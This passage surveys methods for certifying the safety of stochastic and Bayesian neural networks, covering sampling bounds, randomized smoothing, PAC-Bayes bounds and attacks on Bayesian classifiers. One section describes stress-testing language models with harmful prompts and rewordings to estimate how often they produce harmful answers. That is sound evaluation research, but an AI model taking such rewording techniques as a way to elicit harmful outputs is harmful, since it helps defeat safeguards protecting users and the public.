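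An engineer who sees one failure can't just extend the test to 9.2 million runs, because a second chance to pass adds to the risk of a false certificate. The engineer has to divide that risk between the two checks in advance. One valid plan is to certify the network after 7.6 million runs without a failure, or after 10 million runs with at most one. Each check then has a 0.05% chance of passing a network that is too unreliable, for a total of 0.1%.

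### Searching for rare failures

Importance splitting estimates small probabilities with far fewer runs. It breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, so that a probability of one in a million becomes, say, six steps of one in ten. The method needs a score that measures how close a run came to failing, such as the wrong class's lead over the right one. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, used this procedure:

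1. Draw 10,000 random samples and compute their scores.
2. Set a threshold that a tenth of the samples reach.
3. Discard the rest, and copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 samples again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps that preserve the original distribution, and reject any step that falls below the threshold.
5. Return to step 2 with the new scores, until the threshold reaches the score at which the network fails.

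The product of the surviving shares is the estimate.

Webb and colleagues tested 500 safety properties of a small network that predicts car collisions. The network was fixed and the inputs were random. Some inputs violated 172 of the properties. Plain sampling with 10 billion inputs per property found no violation for 8 of these, while splitting found violations for all 172. A typical splitting run took 3 seconds, compared with about 3 minutes for plain sampling.

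In a stochastic network, the samples would be settings of the noise sources. A simulator can change these settings slightly and rerun the network, as step 4 requires, but nobody can do this with the thermal noise in a real chip.

Splitting gives an estimate, not a certificate. The estimate is unbiased only if the small steps explore everything above each threshold, and the score may not rise gradually before some failures. Suppose one kind of failure has probability 10⁻⁹ and a gradually rising score leads to it, while another has probability 10⁻⁶ but lies in an isolated region that small steps never reach. The first 10,000 samples have only a 1% chance of including the isolated region. Splitting will therefore usually return about 10⁻⁹, which is a thousand times too low, and repeated runs will mostly agree.

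Importance sampling has a similar weakness. It draws from a distorted distribution in which failures are common, and weights each failure by the ratio of its original probability to its distorted one. Suppose a network fails when a standard normal noise source exceeds 4.75, which happens about once in a million runs. If we shift the mean of the noise to 4.75, half of the runs fail, and weighting them gives an accurate estimate. If the network also fails below −4.75, the true failure rate doubles, but the shifted noise almost never falls there, so the estimate stays the same. A sample that did land at −4.75 would have a weight of about 5 × 10¹⁴. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage, which can cause huge weights or make the estimator collapse.

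*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares such methods on estimating how often a random input makes a small language model rank a given word fragment first. The true probabilities were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and earlier researchers had measured them with 4.3 billion samples per input distribution. Importance sampling over the inputs often returned zero for the rarest events. A method that recombines parts of the model's internal activations tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to the activations and came closer on average, but some of their estimates were far too low because the distribution they had fitted to the activations was wrong in the tails.

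A certificate has to allow for failures in regions the search never visited. If we know nothing more about the network, only ordinary draws can rule these out, and ruling out a failure rate of one in a million again takes 6.9 million draws.

### From one input to a whole set

Running the network at one input gives no guarantee about its behavior at another. For a finite list of inputs, we can reuse the same draws and divide the permitted error among the inputs. With 1,000 inputs and a joint confidence of 99.9%, this takes 13.8 million draws without a failure, compared with 6.9 million for one input, and the network must process all 1,000 inputs in each draw. This method doesn't work for a continuous set T, which contains infinitely many inputs. Drawing inputs at random from T doesn't help against an attacker, because the bad inputs may fill so little of T that sampling never finds them.

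Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a single draw of the weights gives a network that is safe on all of T. In *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) estimate this probability by combining sampling with ordinary verification. Each sampled weight vector defines a fixed network, which a verifier can check on all of T. The verdict is a yes-or-no outcome with an unknown probability, like a single run in the earlier calculations. If 688 sampled networks all pass, probabilistic robustness is at least 99%, with 99.9% confidence. Because the weights are fixed during each check, the method avoids the vanishingly small probabilities of weight boxes.

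Each check takes a lot of computation, so Cardelli and colleagues try to stop early. They want an estimate within 0.075 of the truth at 92.5% confidence, which requires 292 draws under the Hoeffding formula. A sharper bound by Massart requires fewer draws if the probability is near 0 or 1, but it depends on the probability being estimated. The algorithm therefore computes a 95% confidence interval after every draw, puts the least favourable value from that interval into Massart's bound, and stops once it has made the required number of draws. If the whole interval lies below 0.1, at most 171 draws are enough, and if it lies above 0.9, at most 181.

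This stopping rule is adapted from earlier work on statistical model checking. Such a rule needs its own proof because an ordinary confidence interval is less reliable than its stated confidence level if one recomputes it after every draw and uses the result to decide when to stop.

The verifier worked only on small problems. Cardelli and colleagues used it on a network with 512 hidden neurons that distinguished handwritten ones from sevens, and they let only a small marked part of each image vary. The estimated robustness depended strongly on the method of approximating the posterior. With Monte Carlo dropout, it jumped between 1 and 0 as they enlarged T or tightened the limit on the output's change, but it changed gradually with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower method that assumes no particular shape for the posterior.

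For whole images, and for a traffic sign network with more than four million weights, they replaced the verifier with an attack that searches for a bad input. The attack can prove a draw unsafe but, unlike the verifier, it can't prove one safe, because a better attack might succeed where it failed. The share of draws that survive therefore estimates an upper limit on probabilistic robustness, which can refute a claim that the network is robust but can't support one.

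Using a verifier and an attack together bounds probabilistic robustness from both sides. Suppose the verifier proves 970 of 1,000 draws safe, the attack breaks 10, and 20 remain undecided. We count the undecided draws as unsafe for the lower bound and as safe for the upper bound. The Clopper–Pearson method then gives a range of about 95% to 99.7%, with 99.9% confidence.

### Which randomness do the runs sample?

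The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that the runs are independent and that each has the same failure probability. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing control policies, meets these conditions by drawing a new starting state and new noise for every test episode. On hardware, the conditions can fail unnoticed. For example, ten thousand runs within a minute may all share the same temperature and the same supply-voltage disturbance.

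A chip's permanent errors are a more serious problem. Each run draws new read noise, but the programming errors stay the same, so even millions of runs on one chip certify only that chip. Together, those runs provide only one sample of the chips the production line makes.

Suppose the specification requires nearly all chips to fail on at most one run in a thousand at a given input. We can test 688 independently made chips with 6,905 runs each, or 4.75 million runs in total. If no run fails, we can be 99.9% confident that at least 99% of chips would pass the same test. A chip that exceeds the failure limit has less than a 0.1% chance of passing, so at least 98.9% of chips are within the limit. Running one chip 4.75 million times would give no information about the others. The 688 chips must be a random sample of production, because chips from the same wafer may share defects.

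### Scenario optimisation

Scenario optimisation replaces a condition on a probability with the same condition on every one of N samples. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, used its simplest form for fixed classifiers with random input noise. They compute the lead of the right class over a chosen wrong class for each sample and take the smallest lead, r. If r ≥ 0 and

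N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + 1)

then the noise causes this misclassification with probability at most ε, at confidence 1 − δ. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula requires about 25,000 samples. The condition r ≥ 0 just means that no sample failed, and for that the Clopper–Pearson bound needs only about 11,500.

On ReLU networks for MNIST, Anderson and Sojoudi certified noise ranges 7 to 44 times as large as PROVEN did. PROVEN's bounds rest on worst-case limits but have no sampling error. Each of Anderson and Sojoudi's certificates rules out only one randomly chosen wrong class. Using the correct class's smallest lead over all wrong classes would remove this restriction without more samples.

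Scenario optimisation is more useful for finding a region that contains most outputs. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, fit a set around the sampled outputs and use it to locate new outputs and certify that they are safe. RAC-BNN, the sampling method of Zhang and colleagues, does something similar for Bayesian neural networks. In their MNIST example, each output is a pair of probabilities, one for the right class and one for the strongest wrong class. The method surrounds the sampled pairs with a polygon whose 16 sides have fixed directions, and pushes each side inwards until it touches a sample.

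Of 666 independent draws, at most 16 can lie outside the polygon around the other 665, because such a draw must be the outermost in one of the polygon's 16 directions. Each of the 666 is equally likely to have come last, so a new draw falls outside the polygon around the previous 665 with an average probability of at most 16/666, or 2.4%. The theorem that Zhang and colleagues use guarantees, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of outputs fall outside a polygon built from 665 samples.

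Fifty-nine draws without a failure would be enough to prove, at that confidence, that at most 5% of outputs are wrong. But the polygon lets the user choose the question after seeing it, because whatever is true of the whole polygon is true of at least 95% of outputs. The preprint called the polygon a "sound" approximation. Zhang and colleagues changed this to the more accurate "probabilistically sound" in the version that a conference accepted in 2025.

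### Certifying the worst quarter of cases

RAC-BNN also bounds the CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction of cases. For a classifier, the loss is the probability of the most likely wrong class minus the probability of the right class, so −1 is ideal and 1 is a confident error. The table gives the results for three kinds of random change to the images. Each value has a stated error of ±0.1.

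| Dataset and change | All cases | Worst half | Worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pixel noise | −0.999 | −0.999 | −0.999 |
| MNIST, rotation | −0.998 | −0.998 | −0.997 |
| MNIST, contrast | −0.997 | −0.993 | −0.986 |
| Fashion-MNIST, pixel noise | −0.191 | 0.443 | 0.885 |
| Fashion-MNIST, rotation | −0.119 | 0.525 | 0.964 |
| Fashion-MNIST, contrast | −0.152 | 0.562 | 0.849 |

The Fashion-MNIST network looks acceptable on average, but in the worst quarter of cases it gives wrong answers with high confidence. The images are also random, so the results do not cover an attacker who chooses them.

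Estimating how a network performs on a smaller fraction of the worst outcomes takes more samples. For MNIST, Zhang and colleagues list 2,520 samples for the overall average at 95% confidence, 9,835 for the worst half and 38,844 for the worst quarter. Halving the fraction roughly quadruples the number of samples needed, and so does halving the permitted error.

The formula behind these numbers works only for outputs with three or more dimensions. The loss has only one, which makes one of the formula's constants negative. The stated error still holds, because it can be obtained from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the gap between a sampled and a true cumulative distribution. For the same 2,520 samples, that limit is ±0.054.

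A second problem, which could matter more, is that the outputs may not be independent. Both parts of RAC-BNN require independent outputs, so each output needs a new image and a new weight vector. Zhang and colleagues describe drawing a group of images and a group of weight vectors, then computing outputs for pairs of them. If they used every pair, 26 images and 26 weight vectors would give 676 outputs but only 26 independent draws of the network, and the guarantees would not follow.

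### Language models that choose words at random

Most language models pick each token, a word or part of a word, at random from a computed distribution, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer in one run and a harmful one in the next. Sampling works well here because the weights are fixed and the randomness is new in every run. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to one fixed prompt at a time and adds a lower bound that holds with certainty.

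The lower bound treats all possible answers as a tree that branches at every token. The probability of a partial answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Once a partial answer is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful, so the algorithm can add the partial answer's whole probability to the lower bound. The algorithm uses the model's internal activations to guess which branches will be harmful. A bad guess wastes time but never makes the bound false, as with unsafe weight boxes.

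In one test, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answer and put an upper limit of about 5% on the probability of one, at 95% confidence. The tree search proved a lower limit of about 4 in ten million. The true probability could be anywhere in between. The lower limit shows that the model is not perfectly safe. Only the upper limit could support a safety claim, and it improves only with more samples.

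Those samples take a lot of computation for large models. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports certificates for 50 harmful prompts, with a million samples per prompt in each configuration. The full set of tests took about two weeks on eight data-centre GPUs. Each certificate has 99% confidence on its own, so the chance that at least one of the 50 is wrong could be as high as 50%.

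*Lumos* (2025) covers more than one prompt by certifying a statement about a distribution of prompts, for example that the answer is safe with probability at least 0.99 when the prompt comes from a stated distribution of harmful requests. The tester draws independent prompts, counts the safe answers and applies the Clopper–Pearson bound. The certificate is valid, but it averages over prompts, so it can hold even if one prompt in 5,000 always produces a harmful answer.

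Small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated this probability for hundreds of harmful requests. They used importance sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of each model, which needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. They then had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate rose from about 1.4 in ten million with the original wording to 1.4 in a thousand with the worst rewording. A certificate for the original wording would not cover the reworded request, and a certificate for a distribution of requests would cover it only to the extent that the distribution includes such rewordings.

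Angell and colleagues also used a sample of tested prompts to predict the worst risk among new ones, and the predictions were accurate. But the researchers had made both sets by randomly splitting one collection of rewordings, so the "new" prompts came from the same distribution as the tested ones and often from the same original requests. Real users may ask different things, and attackers look for prompts that testers did not think of. The tests also covered only single questions. In a conversation, the next prompt depends on the last answer, so a certificate would need a model of how users reply.

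## Can randomness make a network easier to certify?

Randomness makes certification easier if a designer adds noise of a known form to the input and takes the network's most common answer over many noisy copies. This method, called randomized smoothing, gives guarantees for image classifiers that are far too large for weight boxes. Researchers can also use random weights to bound a network's average error on new data. Better attacks have contradicted some researchers' claims that Bayesian networks are inherently robust.

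### A vote over noisy copies

Take any classifier f, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel and returns the class that f is most likely to choose:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P( f(x + ε) = c )

where ε is the noise. Earlier researchers had proved guarantees for such votes, but their bounds were loose. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the best possible one.

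Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and f classifies a noisy copy of x as A with probability p, which is above one half. An attacker changes the image by a vector of length r, so the squares of the pixel changes add up to r². This shifts the distribution of noisy copies by a distance r without changing its shape. We want to know how far this shift can lower the probability of A.

Let t be the position of a noisy copy along the direction of the attack, measured from x. The shift multiplies the probability density at that position by

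exp( (rt − r²/2) / σ² )

which grows with t. The probability of A therefore falls the most if f answers A wherever t is below some threshold and B everywhere else. Before the attack, t is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so the threshold has to be σΦ⁻¹(p). Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal number stays below with probability p. After the attack, t has mean r, and the probability of A is

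Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

This is above one half as long as r is less than the certified radius, σ·Φ⁻¹(p). The same radius is valid with more than two classes, because the other classes together have probability 1 − p. No larger radius can be certified from p alone, because the worst-case classifier's vote flips just beyond this one.

For example, let σ be 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and suppose f assigns the label "cat" to 97,700 of 100,000 noisy copies of a photograph. By the Clopper–Pearson bound, p is at least 97.55%, with 99.9% confidence. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9755) is about 1.97, the radius is 0.98, and no shorter change to the photograph can alter the vote.

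A change of length 1 could move 1,000 pixels by 8 grey levels each, as Cohen and colleagues point out. If an attacker spreads it evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a typical photograph, each value changes by only two thirds of a grey level. The noise is much longer, about 194 at σ = 0.5.

### Why the layers do not matter

The proof uses only p and the shape of the noise, so the number of layers and weights doesn't matter. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the black-box property of smoothing. Unlike ordinary sampling, smoothing can use runs at one image to certify infinitely many images around it, because the noisy copies of two neighbouring images overlap by a known amount.

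The theorem also allows the base classifier to be random. A stochastic network qualifies if it draws new internal noise on every run. If it draws the noise only once, the certificate covers only the chip or weight vector that produced the samples.

Internal noise does not increase the radius in this theorem, but the same argument can give a radius from internal noise that is additive and Gaussian. Suppose a network adds fresh, independent noise of standard deviation σ to every weighted sum in its first layer, and the layer's weight matrix has spectral norm s. Changing the image by r shifts these sums by at most s·r, so the vote over many runs stays the same for r < σ·Φ⁻¹(p)/s. The argument does not work for random weights, because changing the input also changes the size of the noise. An error of 0.1 in a weight changes the sum by 0.2 if the input is 2 and by 0.3 if it is 3.

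### What the certificate covers

Smoothing certifies the vote, not the base classifier. A single noisy run can still misclassify the input, with a probability that grows with the distance from x. In the cat example, the formula guarantees that one run is right with probability at least 97.55% at x itself, 83% at a distance of 0.5, and only 50% at the edge of the certified radius.

The certificate also applies to an exact vote over infinitely many copies, which no system can compute. In the practical version by Cohen and colleagues, the classifier abstains when a finite vote is too close. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can force the system to abstain by pushing an image towards a tie.

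A certified answer can also be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of class, whether or not the current class is correct. They imagine a classifier that ignores its input and gives the same answer with probability 0.75. Every image then gets a certified radius of 0.67σ, although the classifier is useless. An image that an attacker has already altered can also get a certificate for the wrong class.

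### Accuracy and computing cost

The table shows the certified accuracy that Cohen and colleagues achieved on 500 ImageNet test images, using the best noise level for each radius. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least that radius.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
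| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A larger radius requires more noise, which hides details of the picture. Sampling more copies instead increases the radius only slightly. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius is about 3.8σ, and with a million copies it is about 4.35σ. Each ImageNet certificate took 110 seconds to compute.

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, still list two main obstacles. The base classifier usually needs training on noisy images, and a tight certificate typically takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs per input. Their method goes back to following the noise through the layers. It replaces most of the network with a linear approximation around the image, treats the raw scores as Gaussian, and draws samples from a simple distribution over class probabilities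 fitted to those scores. This made certification up to 494 times faster on small devices. They argue that the guarantee remains valid, but their samples come from an approximation of the network, and the confidence bound does not cover the approximation's error.

Denoising each noisy copy before it reaches the classifier avoids the need for retraining. The theorem still applies, because the denoiser and the classifier together form a base classifier. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, are good denoisers. However, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) shows that these models estimate the noise inaccurately and return images unlike those the classifier was trained on. Training the classifier on the most misleading of these images raised its certified accuracy, so some extra training is still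 worthwhile.

*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) smooths a regression predictor with random outputs and certifies that the smoothed predictor's outputs stay within a set of boxes. The bounds can get looser as the outputs split into more clusters. The method is also unsuitable where the smoothed output has to match the original, as in a physics simulation.

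Networks without randomness have become stronger competitors. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents image classifiers whose layers never increase the distance between two inputs. The top class's lead in score over the runner-up then gives a certified radius directly, with no sampling error. The largest model has two billion weights and certifies 22.4% of ImageNet images at radius 1, with an ordinary accuracy of 41.0%. The smoothed classifier of 2019 is still ahead on both measures at that radius.

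### PAC-Bayes bounds on the average error

Random weights also help to answer a different question, which is how often a trained network will err on new data. PAC-Bayes bounds limit this error rate using only the training data. The version in García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, holds with probability at least 1 − δ for n ≥ 8:

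kl( R̂ ‖ R ) ≤ [ KL(Q ‖ Q₀) + ln(2√n / δ) ] / n

- n is the number of training examples, drawn independently from the same source as the future data.
- Q₀ is a distribution over weights that the user fixes before seeing the data, and Q is the distribution after training.
- R̂ is the error rate on the training examples, averaged over weights drawn from Q.
- R is the corresponding error rate on new data, which the bound limits.
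- KL(Q ‖ Q₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training has moved the distribution. If a Gaussian weight keeps its standard deviation s and its mean moves by m, it adds m²/(2s²).
- kl(a ‖ b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) is the same measure for two error rates.

As the noise level s shrinks to zero, the penalty term m²/(2s²) becomes infinite, so in this form the bound gives no guarantee for a network with fixed weights. With more noise, the network can stay closer to Q₀, but it usually makes more errors on the training data. Q and Q₀ are often called the posterior and prior, but *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) points out that no likelihood links them as it would in Bayesian inference.

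García-Pérez and colleagues trained a three-layer network with 600 neurons per hidden layer on MNIST. Its training error was at most 17.4%, and the divergence divided by n was 0.065. Solving the inequality for R gives a certified error of at most 33.5%, at 97.5% confidence. The measured test error was 16.3%. With further tuning, they lowered the certified bound to 31.5%.

A certificate from test data would be much tighter. If the network misclassifies 16.3% of 10,000 test images, with new weights drawn for each image, its true error is at most about 17% at the same confidence. The advantage of PAC-Bayes is that every labelled example can be used for training.

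On CIFAR-10, the best certificate bounded the error at 73.8%, compared with 90% for guessing, and it was for a small network with 9,946 parameters. Bounds for networks of nine or more layers were no better than guessing. Choosing Q₀ using some of the data gives tighter bounds, but García-Pérez and colleagues argue that on harder tasks this amounts to setting aside a test set. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) derives a bound of the same form whose penalty does not depend on the number of weights.

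Even a tight PAC-Bayes bound would not certify the network's behaviour on a given input, because a network with a low average error can still fail in every run on a few rare inputs. The bound also averages over the weights, so with one-time noise, the weights drawn can have a higher error rate than the average. If the average error is 1%, up to a tenth of the draws could have an error rate of 10%.

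A bound can include attacks in the loss, as *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) does for linear models. Such a bound limits the average loss under attack, but not the loss at a particular input.

### Do Bayesian networks resist attacks by nature?

Bayesian networks average over many weight vectors, which might cancel out the weaknesses of individual networks. Several groups reported such an effect. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) found Bayesian networks much more robust than an ordinary one, but they had designed the attacks against the ordinary network. The result therefore does not show how well the Bayesian networks would withstand attacks designed for them.

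*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) gives a theoretical reason. Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, because it shows which pixel changes increase the loss fastest. Photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and the paper treats that part as a smooth surface.

With unlimited data and a large enough network, training reaches zero loss everywhere on this surface. The loss then doesn't change along the surface, so any gradient must point straight off it. The data say nothing about what happens off the surface, so networks that agree on all photographs can differ there. If the prior favours none of them, Carbone and colleagues argue, every network whose loss rises in some direction has an equally likely counterpart whose loss falls in that direction. The gradients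 then cancel in the average:

E_w[ ∇_x L(x, w) ] = 0

where L(x, w) is the loss of the network with weights w on image x. An attack that follows the average gradient has no direction to go in.

The theorem requires infinite data, complete training of a very large network, the exact posterior and an uninformative prior. Carbone and colleagues acknowledged that these conditions never hold in practice and that no rigorous test shows how close a real network comes to meeting them, but they still expected averaging to give considerable protection.

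Even under ideal conditions, a zero gradient does not make a network robust. Suppose that at distance t from the surface, the averaged probability of the right class is 0.9 − 5t². Its slope at t = 0 is zero, but at t = 0.3 the probability has fallen to 0.45. An attacker can also start from a slightly altered image that lies off the surface, where the theorem doesn't apply.

Carbone and colleagues compared gradient attacks with random changes of the same size. On MNIST, a network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo kept an accuracy of 97.0% under their strongest gradient attack, but only 85.0% under random changes. Random changes also did more damage than either gradient attack in two of the other three comparisons. Carbone and colleagues took these results as evidence that vanishing gradients protect the network. But the network misclassified 15% of the randomly changed images, so the best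 possible attack would leave its accuracy at 85% or lower, and the 97.0% figure only shows that the gradient attack was weak.

A follow-up paper, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), argued that the averaged prediction can be robust even if every sampled network is vulnerable. It also reported good results against attacks that use no gradients.

### Attacks on the averaged prediction

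*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) examined the published code behind several of these claims. Carbone and colleagues had averaged the loss gradients of the individual networks, but a user relies on the networks' averaged prediction. Feng and colleagues therefore attacked the loss of the averaged prediction, an approach known as expectation over transformation.

Raising the average loss and lowering the average probability of the right class can require opposite changes to the image. Suppose one random draw gives the right class a probability of 0.9, and a certain change to the image lowers it at a rate of 1. Another draw gives 0.1, and the same change raises it at a rate of 0.2. The average probability falls at a rate of 0.4, so an attacker should make this change. But the loss is −ln(probability), so its slope is 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 for the first draw and −0.2/0.1 = −2 for the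 second, which average to about −0.44. The change therefore lowers the average loss, and an attacker who raises the average loss instead moves the image the opposite way and improves the averaged prediction.

The code also had numerical faults. Very large raw scores exceeded the range of the computer's arithmetic, which gave gradients of exactly zero for many images. The code applied the softmax twice, which turns a probability of 100% for one of ten classes into 23% and distorts the loss that the attack tries to increase.

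After Feng and colleagues corrected these faults, the accuracy of the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network under attack fell from the reported 97.0% to 2.2%. For a network trained with variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior, it fell from 93.8% to 0.07%. Feng and colleagues dispute only the experiments, not the theorem.

They then trained their own networks with four methods of approximating the posterior. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the accuracy of the Bayesian networks fell from 93–95% to 4–5%, and that of an ordinary network fell to 4.7%. They found no significant difference between the two kinds of network at smaller changes either.

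The uncertainty of a Bayesian network offers little protection against such attacks. Feng and colleagues made networks more confident about altered images than clean ones, so a system that rejects uncertain inputs would discard the clean images first. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) also attacks the uncertainty directly. In its tests on a network trained on digits, a strong attack on images of letters nearly erased the difference in uncertainty between the letters and the digits.

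The defenders do not appear to have published a reply. Wicker co-authored the 2020 theorem but had already warned, in *Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), that anecdotal evidence of robustness is not enough for safety-critical uses. More recent work tries to train for robustness instead of expecting it. For instance, *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains Bayesian networks against a model of the attacker and tests them with an attack by Feng and colleagues. Training for certifiable posteriors goes further, because its goal is a proof of robustness.

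### How noisy gradients hide a weakness

An attack on the right loss can still fail if it uses too few draws. Suppose the true slope of the loss for some pixel is 1, but the slope in a single draw varies around it with a standard deviation of 10. One draw then gives the correct sign only 54% of the time. An attack that moves each pixel according to this sign changes the image almost at random, and the network looks robust. Averaging more draws doesn't make the network any weaker, but it gives the correct sign more often, 84% of the time with 100 draws and 99.9% with 1,000.

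Feng and colleagues found this mistake in the tests of a defence that Zhang and others proposed in 2021. Each gradient in those tests came from a single random network. After Feng and colleagues corrected the mistake and used standard attack settings, accuracy under a one-step attack fell from 44.2% to 24.0%. In their own attacks, 10 draws per step were enough to break every network.

They recommend checking that the gradients do not vanish, attacking a few sampled networks with their weights held fixed, and enlarging the permitted change until the network fails. If each pixel may change by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so high measured accuracy means the attack is faulty.

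## What happens to the guarantee if the noise model is wrong?

If the noise model is wrong, the proof remains valid for the network in the model but may not apply to the network in use. Randomized smoothing largely escapes this problem because the designer generates the noise in software. When the noise comes from hardware, or from a posterior that someone had to approximate, the noise model is a claim about the world and can be false. A complete model specifies:

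- **The distribution of each noise source, including its tails.** A Gaussian quantity lies more than five standard deviations above its mean with a probability of about 3 in ten million. For a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, with the same standard deviation, the probability is about 1,500 times higher.
- **The correlations between sources.** They determine whether errors cancel or add up.
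- **The time scale.** The same physical effect can be permanent in one part of a chip and temporary in another. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference*, study a design that writes a language model's record of earlier tokens into analog cells. Programming errors in the weights stay for the life of the chip, but errors in this record are new for every text.
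- **The operating conditions.** Noise can depend on the temperature, the supply voltage, the age of the chip and the signal itself.

### How small errors in the model add up

Suppose 100 neurons each have noise with variance 1, and the next neuron averages their outputs. The noise in the average has variance 1/100 if the neurons' noise is independent, but 1 if they all share the same noise. Suppose also that the output is unsafe when the average noise exceeds 0.5. If the noise is Gaussian and independent, this threshold is five standard deviations away and the failure probability is about 3 in ten million, compared with 31% if the noise is shared.

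Each neuron has the same distribution whether the noise is independent or correlated, so tests of single neurons cannot reveal the correlation. If every pair of neurons has a correlation of only 0.01, the variance of the average roughly doubles and the failure probability rises about 700-fold, to 2 in 10,000.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. At a distance of 0.1, an event with a modelled probability of 0.1% could have a true probability as high as 10.1%.

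If a network has 1,000 independent noise sources and each differs from its model by a distance of 0.0001, we can pair each real noise value with a modelled one so that the two differ with probability 0.0001. The chance that any pair differs is then at most 0.1, and if none does, the real and modelled networks give the same output. A certified safety probability of 99.9% could therefore be as low as 89.9% in reality. *Computing the partition function of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model is hard on average* (2018), a paper on the physics of disordered magnets, uses this argument to prove the general rule that the joint distance is at most the sum of the individual distances.

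Rare defects come close to the upper limit, where the individual distances add up. If each of 1,000 memory cells is stuck with probability 0.0001 and the model ignores this, 9.5% of chips have at least one stuck cell. Small, smooth errors do less harm. Shifting the mean of one Gaussian by 0.00025 standard deviations gives the same individual distance of 0.0001, but shifting all 1,000 means gives a joint distance of only about 0.003. *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (2024) points out that the general upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of n for n sources, and that both are attainable. The individual distances alone are therefore not enough to determine how wrong a certificate is.

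With a million sources at the same distance, the sum is 100, which gives no guarantee. Measuring each source more precisely takes a lot of data. An error of 0.02% in a Gaussian's standard deviation produces a distance of 0.0001, and estimating the standard deviation that precisely takes about 12 million readings.

### What measured noise models miss

BrainScaleS-2 is an analog chip that multiplies by sending current pulses and collecting their charge. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, describes a model of the chip built from direct measurements. The model has a lookup table for each multiplier, a saturation curve for each column of the chip, and Gaussian noise whose strength depends on the column and the number of active inputs.

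A speech recognition network trained with this model was 76.0% accurate in software but only 41.0% accurate on the chip. Klein and coworkers suspected that the order of the pulses mattered. They trained a flexible model of each column twice, once with the inputs in their true order and once with the order scrambled. The true order reduced the mean squared error from 0.9 to 0.5, and networks trained with that model reached 53.4% on the chip, compared with 44.5% for the scrambled version. On this chip, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum, which the first model did not account for. Training directly on the chip gave 66.8%, so even the better model was incomplete. A certificate based on the first model could have been correct for the network in software and still not have applied to the chip.

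An accurate model can also become outdated, because noise levels drift. In simulations that Klein reports, networks trained at one noise level did best at that level and quickly lost accuracy at others. Varying the noise level during training made them more tolerant, but too much variation reduced their accuracy.

A noise model that closely fits measured errors may still be too inaccurate for a certificate. Feng and colleagues fitted a noise model to measured errors in matrix-vector multiplication on their 16-chip cluster. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the fitted and measured errors was 0.003, compared with 0.246 for an uncalibrated Gaussian. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence, or 0.039. For 26 independent outputs, these bounds add up to more than 1, the largest possible total variation distance. The comparison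 also uses a single histogram of errors, which contains no information about correlations.

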